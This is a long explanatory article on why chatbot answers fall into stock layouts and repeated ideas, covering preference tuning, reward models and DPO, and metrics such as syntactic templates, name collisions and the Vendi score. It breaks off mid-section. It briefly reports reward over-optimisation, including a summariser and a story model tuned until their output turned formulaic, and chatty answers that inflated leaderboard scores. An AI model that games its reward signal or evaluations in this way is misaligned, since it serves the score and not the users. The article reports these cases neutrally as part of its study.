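# Formulaic and overly structured chatbot answers: causes and measurement

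## How chatbots are tuned, and what formulaic output means

Formulaic output is a loose term for AI chatbots' tendency to answer very different questions in the same format, with a stock opening, a heading, bullets that each begin with a bold phrase, and a closing offer of more help. People also use the term when a chatbot repeats the same few ideas each time someone asks. Users and researchers have complained of both since at least 2022. Most explanations point to the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

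An invented example shows the difference in shape. Suppose someone wants to know whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One possible answer:

> Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day in portions, and heat it until it steams all the way through.

And another:

> **Freezing Cooked Rice: A Quick Guide**
>
> Great question! Cooked rice freezes very well if you follow a few simple steps.
>
> - **Cool it quickly:** Spread the rice on a tray so that it stops steaming.
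> - **Portion it out:** Freeze single servings in flat bags on the day you cook it.
> - **Reheat it thoroughly:** Heat the rice until it steams all the way through.
>
> **The Bottom Line**
>
> Freezing rice is an easy way to save time and cut waste. Would you like some recipes that use it?

The long version is about four times as long as the short one. It adds the tray and the flat bags, and a reader could reasonably prefer it. But it looks formulaic because its structure would work almost unchanged for an answer about passport renewals or back pain.

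### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant.

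Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. From these pairs the model learns the question-and-answer format and the layout habits of the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others copied, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million two years later, most of them written by other AI models.

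Example answers show the model one way to respond, but not which of two acceptable answers people would prefer. Developers therefore also collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with a judgment from a person or another AI model about which is better. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the label records only which one was judged better. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred.

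From these results they train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

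When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. As Lambert notes, only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one) across all the pairs. Since each answer gets a single score, its accuracy, warmth and layout all contribute to the same number. If raters even slightly prefer bulleted answers, bullets can raise an answer's score.

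The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The whole procedure, from preference pairs onwards, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model only approximates what people like, so training too hard against its scores produces text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. To limit this, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, which is the model as it stood when this stage began. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

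Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, again with the reference policy as the baseline. Lambert, who helped to build Tülu 3, prints the model's answers to the question of what RLHF is, before and after DPO. After SFT alone, the 70-billion-parameter version wrote four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it covered similar ground in thirteen list items, each starting with a bold phrase and some grouped under the labels "Applications" and "Challenges". The answer grew longer even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers chosen for a textbook cannot show how often this happens, but the two versions share a base model and the same SFT, so preference tuning is the most likely cause here.

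Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer kind of training, replaces the reward model with a check on whether the answer is right, which is possible for tasks such as mathematics problems and code. This check does not directly reward or discourage headings. Training has also become more complex since InstructGPT's three steps. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading chatbots go through many rounds of training, and some developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one; the Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. The developers of the most complex models do not release full details, so outsiders can seldom tell which stage of training produced a habit they notice in a commercial chatbot.

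### Templates, repetition and similarity between models

"They all sound the same" can mean several things. Answers with different content may share a template, which is a recurring pattern of form. One model may give similar answers each time it gets the same request, which is within-model repetition. Or different companies' chatbots may give much the same answer to that request, which is between-model similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined the last two in more than 70 language models, calling them intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity.

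All of these can occur separately. One example of a template comes from an OpenAI experiment in which researchers deliberately tuned a summariser too hard against its reward model. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its summaries of posts about different personal troubles all followed the same template and shared misspellings such as "postponees", though the content of each summary still matched its post. Another company's model would be unlikely to share the misspellings.

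Chatbot answers can be repetitive even when they have no template or layout, as when the answer is a single number. When Janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model put far more probability on 97 than on any other number. The older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. The bias towards 97 was not common to all models, since other researchers gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, and did not find it.

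Models can also give similar answers without using headings or bullets. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Two models from one company may well share training data, which could explain the match. It is more surprising that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Models can overlap even when neither repeats itself. If two chatbots each suggest twenty different dinners over twenty tries, but both draw on the same twenty dishes, each looks varied on its own, yet a user who has seen every suggestion from one will get nothing new from the other.

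The distinction affects how a user can get a better answer. A user who dislikes the headings can ask for prose, but that won't help someone who wants a fresh idea. That person may have to ask differently or try another model, and switching helps only if the other model's ideas are different.

The usual technical term, mode collapse, blurs the distinction somewhat. Janus borrowed it from research on GANs, an earlier family of generative models with a similar fault. Strictly, it means that a model's output is concentrated on a few of the answers it could give, but Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for both lost variety and the recognisable house style that people call "ChatGPTese".

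### When a fixed shape is useful

A recurring structure is a fault only in comparison with something. Millions of recipes list the ingredients and then number the steps, because cooks shop from the list and follow the steps as they work, and nobody objects to the shared layout. Critics of chatbots have used different comparisons, often without saying which.

Human writing is the most natural baseline for comparison. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) opens with the observation that "No two authors write alike", and that seems a fair standard for stories. It suits the question about cooking rice much less well, since a hundred competent cooks would give nearly the same advice. The baseline is also ambiguous, because fifty answers from one model could be compared with fifty answers from fifty people or with fifty from one person, who would surely start repeating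 themselves too.

The advantage of comparing a chatbot with a base model is that, if the two share their original training, any difference must come from post-training. Janus's comparison doesn't meet this condition, because davinci was probably not the base from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002. A base model's variety also includes output like the gambling law and the 2009 calendar, so not all of it is worth restoring.

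Most users apply a simpler test, whether the format suits the request. On OpenAI's user forum, Sam, in *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, objects to bullets in formal letters and in pieces where the user explicitly asked for paragraphs. A later reply reports the same problem with an email written by ChatGPT 5.2. OpenAI ties format to "clarity and usability" in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But opinions about what a request calls for can change, even within one company. In the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the standing instructions for its chatbot Claude ruled out bullets in reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list. A year later, Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, found a looser rule in a leaked copy of the instructions. It allowed lists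 where they help with clarity, but ruled out formatting in friendly or emotional conversations.

The choice of standard can change what a study measures as well as how the result is judged. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for phone cases. By their analysis, much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains under a stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated-prompt figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. The most important test of layout is whether it fits the request, while repetition is more fairly measured against other good answers to the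 same request, whether people or models wrote them.

### Early complaints, and a mistaken diagnosis

Much of the early evidence concerns models retired long ago. In a 2022 post, Janus reported that text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered the question "are bugs real?" by saying that there is no one answer. The model often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next word. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made little difference at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9. When Janus rewrote part of an answer by hand and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing sentence, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

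The post's title originally blamed RLHF, but Janus added a correction after learning that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on highly scored samples from models. Human ratings had therefore shaped the data by selecting examples to imitate. A reply from Janus's former employer Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and found no consistent sign that it concentrated its probability on fewer outputs than the base model did. The test used only a handful of prompts, most of them requests for random numbers.

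A commenter on the reply thought it had measured the wrong thing. The commenter cited an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano, included in Janus's post, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, so that every story ended in a wedding party. Such a model could still vary its wording considerably, and a word-by-word measure would not detect the repeated ending. The objection is a good one, but it leaves the question of cause open. The episode still shows that a model can become repetitive without reinforcement learning, which counts against blaming RLHF for the whole problem.

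When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. It attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. By August 2024, Anthropic was instructing Claude never to begin a reply with the stock opening "Certainly" (Willison, 2024). Lambert uses the word "chattiness" for the period's combination of growing length, heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists. Much like OpenAI, he argues that people who compare answers quickly often find the longer one more thorough, and that training follows the average rater's preferences. Chattiness also raised scores on public leaderboards until tests such as AlpacaEval and WildBench added corrections for length.

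Companies now routinely update their chatbots to make answers less formulaic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in March 2026 to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". In early May, OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which avoids needless follow-up questions and cluttered formatting in casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI updated that model later the same month, promising fewer "bullet-heavy responses". Answers may remain formulaic even without bullets. Breunig complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why.

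## Measuring templated form in an answer

The simplest way to measure formulaic layout is to count formatting marks. Chatbots usually format answers in Markdown, a plain-text code in which a hash sign starts a heading, a hyphen starts a bullet and double asterisks surround bold text. A short script can therefore count the marks in thousands of answers. In the longer answer about freezing rice, it would count three bullets, five bold phrases and no emoji. It would also count no headings, because the two lines that work as headings are only in bold.

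Even an accurate count needs interpretation. Longer answers have room for more bullets, so a fair comparison uses a rate, such as bullets per thousand words or the share of answers with at least one list. Neither rate distinguishes the steps of a recipe from an argument broken into fragments, and both leave out lists written in a paragraph as "First", "Second" and so on. A count of bold text includes warnings about drug doses and decorative labels alike. A count of headings likewise combines useful ones in a long reference answer with unnecessary ones above two sentences. Emoji counts can mislead if the researcher ignores the user's messages, since the model may only be matching the user's style.

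### Stock phrases

Stock openings and closings are harder to count, because the researcher must first decide which phrases qualify. A script that counts "Certainly" will show an improvement if the model switches to "Absolutely". Researchers can instead compare all the words in model and human texts to find the ones the model overuses. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes a score for finding overused words without a hand-picked list.

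Comparing chatbot text with human text can reveal a stock opening that nobody was looking for. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with what the human author had written next. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small tuned model, used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, partly because it sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". The base version of the same model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often, but largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. Because the ratios are identical, distinguishing a habit from repetition in one text requires counting the texts that contain each word. By that measure, GPT-4o's overuse of "tapestry" is a habit, since the word appeared in 23%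 of its texts.

Longer phrases are less conspicuous. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in the matching collection of human text, but no reader who saw the phrase once would think it formulaic. The paper also points out that good writers sometimes repeat themselves on purpose, so a high count isn't necessarily a sign of bad style.

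### Syntactic templates

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure that can detect a sentence pattern that recurs with different words, which word counts can't do. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of grammatical categories that recurs in a collection of texts.

The method starts with software that labels every word with its part of speech, using a standard set of 36 tags. Here are the labels for two invented sentences:

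| Part of speech | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | The | This |
| Singular noun | film | recipe |
| Present-tense verb | offers | makes |
| Determiner | a | a |
| Adjective | tender | rich |
| Singular noun | portrait | soup |
| Preposition | of | with |
| Noun | grief (singular) | lentils (plural) |

The next step is to count every run of four to eight consecutive tags. Each of these sentences contains three runs of six tags. The first two runs are the same in both sentences, so they are templates if the threshold is two occurrences. No run of eight tags is a template, because the tag set distinguishes singular nouns from plural ones. Real collections need a higher threshold. For a set of film summaries, Shaib and colleagues kept the hundred most common sequences, the rarest of which occurred four times.

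Finally, the researcher calculates the share of texts that contain at least one template. Both example texts do, so the share is 100%. Adding a third text that says only "Add salt" would lower it to 67%. Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divide the average number of templates per text by the average number of words per text. The three texts contain four templates in 18 words, or about 22 per hundred words.

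Nine tuned models summarised film reviews, news articles and medical studies. On average, 95% of the models' film summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human texts. The human figure is the average of the rates for human-written summaries (46%) and the original reviews (29%). The table compares only the summaries and shows how much correcting for length affects the results.

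| Summaries of | Measure | Human | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Share with a template | 46% | 98% | 99% |
| | Templates per 100 words | 4.0 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| News articles | Share with a template | 36% | 91% | 83% |
| | Templates per 100 words | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Medical studies | Share with a template | 83% | 96% | 99.5% |
| | Templates per 100 words | 4.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

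For film reviews, GPT-4o used hardly more templates per word than people did, so much of the difference in the headline figures comes from length. For news, the models' rate was still about twice the human rate. Medical reviews follow a strict format whoever writes them, and seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than the human authors. The problem with simply counting the texts that contain a template is clearest in the original news articles, which were written by people. Because they were long, 98% of them contained one.

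Shaib and colleagues also ran the tags through a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive files more. By this measure, all nine models were more repetitive than the human summarisers on all three tasks, although text length can also affect compression. Together, the results support the claim that models are more repetitive than people in news and film summaries, but the gap is smaller than the figures of 95% and 38% suggest.

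Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made little difference. OLMo-7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced templates in about 97% of its film summaries at every temperature tested. Shaib and colleagues compared similar temperatures, mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, so a much higher one might have changed the result, though perhaps with less coherent summaries.

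They used the same model to study where the templates come from, because its training data is public. They tagged a sample of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) from its original training text and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. Three quarters of the model's templates were on the list, compared with about a third of the sequences that were not templates. Even the first saved version of the model, from early in its original training, assigned higher probability to text that matched the templates than to other six-word sequences. The model therefore learned most of these patterns before post-training.

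A tuned model could still use an ordinary English pattern far more often than its base version does, and the search of the training data can't rule that out. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, since templates are by definition the sequences that recur most and would probably be common in any large body of English. A better comparison would use the templates that people write. The paper's abstract describes the lower figure as if it came from human text, but the experiment used random sequences.

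### Grammar in different kinds of writing

A template count shows that a pattern recurs, but not whether it suits the text. Linguists call varieties of language such as news reports, conversation and academic papers registers, and each has its own typical grammar. Conversation uses many pronouns, for example, while academic prose relies on nouns. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a set of 67 grammatical and lexical features for comparing registers, and most research on chatbots' grammar uses it.

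Reinhart and colleagues applied 66 of the features to their continuations. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used about twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", as humans did. The two tuned versions of Llama 3 showed similar patterns, but the base versions were close to the human rates. Larger models did not write more like humans than smaller ones. Using only these features, a program correctly identified which of seven sources a text came from 66% of the time, against 14% by chance. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model.

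Because the base and tuned versions of Llama share their original training, this is good evidence that post-training changed the style. It does not show which part of post-training was responsible, since "instruction-tuned" covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

The same shift towards nouns appears when people write with a model's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits to an existing essay, the models cut pronouns by at least 31%. Human revisions changed most parts of speech by less than 5%.

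Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar continuation test on 16 models in English and Czech. They combined Biber's features into broader dimensions, one of which runs from involved, conversational writing to writing that focuses on information. Human authors change style as they write, so they compared each model's continuation with the author's own second half and scaled the difference by how much the two human halves differed. In English, the human second halves were more informational than the first halves, and most models' continuations were more informational still. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts in English, and the older base model davinci-002 also came close.

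Other results complicate the comparison between base and tuned models. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style became closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt. Some of a chatbot's recognisable style may therefore come from its system prompt. In Czech, every model was much further from human style, and no true base model could write usable text. The test may also favour base models, because all they do is continue text. The tuned models tended to answer or summarise the passage until they were instructed to continue it.

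Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, raise another objection, that a long human sample already contains the style the model is supposed to produce. They gave seven tuned open models only a description of the situation, such as who was speaking and about what, and asked for conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. To compare 600 model texts with 600 human ones, they used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

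$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{sim}(H,H) + \text{sim}(M,M) - 2\,\text{sim}(H,M)$$

Here sim(*H*,*H*) is the average similarity in grammar between two human texts, sim(*M*,*M*) between two model texts, and sim(*H*,*M*) between a human text and a model text. The distance grows when the model's texts resemble each other more than they resemble human texts. Two samples of human writing were normally no more than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's writing was farther than that from human writing in every register, and showing a model up to three human examples usually reduced the distance only a little.

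Alibaba's Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, a fully open model, came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The models were less varied than people in four of the five registers. In conversation they were more varied, but still far from sounding like people. Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, which tend not to follow instructions of this kind, so their results can't show what tuning changed.

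Newer models are not necessarily closer to human grammar. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had two generations of models write opening paragraphs for New York Times stories, starting from the headline and first three words. They used a detailed computer grammar of English to identify each sentence's constructions, then measured variety with the Shannon index:

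$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p* is the share of each construction. A writer who used two constructions equally often would score 0.69, and one who used the first 90% of the time would score 0.33. The newspaper's own paragraphs scored about the same in 2023 and 2025, and higher than any model's. The newer models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, scored lower than the older ones. About a third of the newspaper's sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with between 1% and 4% of the newer models' sentences. The prompt had banned bullets, so a count of layout would have missed all this.

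The design can't separate the effect of tuning from that of model age, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were tuned. The prompts also differed. The older models just continued the text, whereas the newer ones had instructions to write like a professional journalist and a suggested length of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged long sentences. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the same model is better evidence about tuning.

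### "Not X but Y"

Some patterns are easy to recognise but hard to count. Many readers associate chatbots with sentences that reject one description to offer a grander one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), whose title uses the classical name for a speaker's self-correction, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The sentence "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Thursday" has almost the same form, but it corrects a real mistake.

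Software that looks only at form can't distinguish a rhetorical figure from other sentences with the same form. When Boggia tested a detector on Italian texts, 82% of its hits in model writing were examples of the figure, but only 17% of those in human writing were. These false hits raise the human baseline and make a model look more normal than it is. Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, since the two annotators agreed only modestly (0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

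Boggia used an English version of the detector to compare three sizes of Anthropic's Claude with human writers in seven genres. The table gives cases per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human | Claude | Claude relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
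| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

In speeches the models used the figure about twice as often as people, and in informal answers only about a fifth as often. An average over all genres would hide both differences. The study is small, with 17 to 28 model passages per genre. Only the results for speeches and informal answers reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for seven tests. The human speeches include ones by Jefferson and Lincoln, so some of the difference may reflect changing taste in oratory, and the human rate for essays comes from a single book, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Comparing each genre with its own human rate is the study's more lasting contribution, because the human rates alone vary more than tenfold.

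### Markers that go out of date

The em dash is probably the best-known sign of chatbot writing. An article from McGill University cites an independent researcher's finding that GPT-4.1 used it 3.28 times as often as human writers in essays. One proposed explanation is that models picked it up from Markdown. Em dash use also depended on the task. Gude and colleagues found very few em dashes in GPT-4o's news paragraphs, though journalists use them often.

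By September 2026 the em dash had become a poor test for AI writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by Graphite, which sells search-optimisation services, compared 10,000 human articles with 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people had before ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also used them much less often, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. Astra used a group of well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve", 29% less often than human writers.

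Other habits had taken their place. Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people, and Gemini used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. Claude Opus 5 used the frame "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often. Of the overused words and phrases Druck identified, 65% were specific to one company's models. They also changed quickly within a company. Astra had slightly more of them than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models shared only 45% of the combined total. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

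Astra's rate of corrective phrases seems to conflict with Boggia's finding that models use "not X but Y" at about the human rate in news, but they could both be right because Boggia tested a different company's models and did not count "rather than". Very large ratios also need some caution. A search through thousands of phrases will pick out those that people hardly ever write, and a few more cases in the human articles could lower such a ratio considerably. The overall distribution of words is less sensitive to this problem. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-6 Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1.

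Character names in fiction are easier to count than most signs, because a name has few innocent reasons to recur in unrelated stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

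$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where *c* is the number of characters with each name and *N* is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters were called Elara and the other six all had different names, the rate would be 12/90, or about 13%. The models averaged 7.3% when the researchers gave no special instructions about names, and a typical model gave its favourite name to more than a fifth of its named characters. These names are not simply the popular ones. In French stories Leo accounted for 16.6% of characters, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

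*The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Gemini repeatedly used the name Aris Thorne, GPT models used Elara Voss, and Claude tended to use the same two names together. These names now appear in fake customer testimonials on commercial websites.

Names don't have to be common in the training data to recur in a model's stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of the open model OLMo 3. Only about 3,053 contained any of 11 unusual words typical of the model's own stories, such as the name Elias, yet these stories had a disproportionate influence on the model's writing. Most of the syntactic templates, by contrast, were already common in the original training text.

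When developers remove a marker that users have noticed, new ones can appear. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. Collisions among names that had already been common almost disappeared, but collisions among new ones rose to 1.4%, which they call a balloon effect. The ban still cut total collisions from 7.3% to about 1.6%. It also made the names less realistic. The share of English names that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath.

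## Measuring variety across many answers

Researchers can use template and word counts to compare answers to unrelated questions. To find out whether a model keeps repeating the same ideas, they send it the same request many times and compare the answers. The common rules for measuring how different two answers are can give quite different results for the same set of answers.

Suppose a model answers "What should I cook tonight?" sixteen times. Eight answers recommend lentil soup in identical words, and the other eight recommend mushroom curry in identical words. Each answer is ten words long and repeats no word, and the soup and curry answers have no words in common. Most people would say the model gave two distinct answers.

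### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure, Distinct, divides the number of different words, or of different short word sequences, by the total number. The sixteen answers contain 160 words but only 20 different ones, so they score 0.125. But the ratio falls as texts get longer, because writers have to reuse words. Psychologists had the same problem when they used the ratio to assess children's speech.

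Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). In place of the total, they divide by the number of different words that a text of the same length would contain if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here *N* is the number of different words, *C* the total number of words and *V* the size of the vocabulary. A program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 would score about 0.97 on the plain ratio after 2,000 words and 0.73 after 20,000, although the program is the same. Its EAD would stay at about 1.

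Crowd workers rated the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems, and EAD matched their ranking more closely than the plain ratio did. For everyday conversations, the rank correlation was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for the plain ratio. For film subtitles, the difference was much smaller, at 0.65 and 0.62. The correction is imperfect because people don't choose words at random, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter posts.

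Neither ratio accounts for paraphrase. If the model reworded its lentil soup suggestion eight times, both ratios would rise even though the suggestion was the same. Researchers therefore often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The usual measure of variety is the average distance over all pairs of answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, of which 56 match and 64 combine soup with curry. If soup and curry had a similarity of 0, the average distance would be 64/120, or 0.53.

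Another approach uses natural language inference (NLI), in which software judges whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a pair of replies 1 point for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 when one implies the other. Soup and curry are compatible suggestions, so the 64 mixed pairs would score 0 and the average over all pairs would be −0.47. If eight of the sixteen answers were "yes" and eight were "no", the average would be +0.07. The score therefore suits questions of opinion better than dinner suggestions. On a factual question, a model would score higher by contradicting itself.

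Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers describe the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Their method starts with a table of the similarities between all *n* answers and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues of that table, λ, add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The score is the exponential of their Shannon index, the measure that Gude and colleagues applied to sentence constructions:

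$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For the two dinners, two eigenvalues are ½ and the other fourteen are 0, so the index is ln 2 and the score is 2. Fifteen soups and one curry would score 1.26. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, when they are completely dissimilar.

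The next table extends the example to other numbers of equally sized groups. Answers are again identical within a group and have nothing in common across groups.

| Groups among 16 answers | EAD | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 |

The average distance rises quickly and then flattens as the number of distinct ideas grows, so it hardly distinguishes eight ideas from sixteen. Friedman and Dieng make this criticism of average similarity in general. They also advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, since varied but nonsensical answers could score very well.

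The Vendi score still depends on the similarity measure. Real embeddings would give soup and curry a similarity above 0, because both answers are short advice about dinner. If their similarity were 0.7, the Vendi score would fall from 2 to 1.53. The average similarity over all pairs would be 0.84, even though the model divides its answers evenly between two dishes.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

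The best-known study of repetition uses average embedding similarity. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open to many good answers, and 100 of these became the test set, ranging from "Name one meaning of life" to a Google ad for a mobile car-cleaning service. Three people checked each of 100 requests, and the majority judged 89 of them open-ended. In about a third of the individual judgments, the reviewer estimated that a request had more than 20 reasonable answers.

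Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a fair amount of randomness. The study claims that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. For the 25 models in the main results, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Rewording the request made little difference. In a separate test of 42 models, similarity averaged 0.821 among answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings.

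Two further results from Jiang and colleagues show that different models gave similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed "just two primary clusters", one around rivers and one around weavers.

### How similar is 0.8?

A score of 0.8 looks very high compared with the roughly 0.1 for unrelated answers. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping embeddings for 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea for 15 requests.

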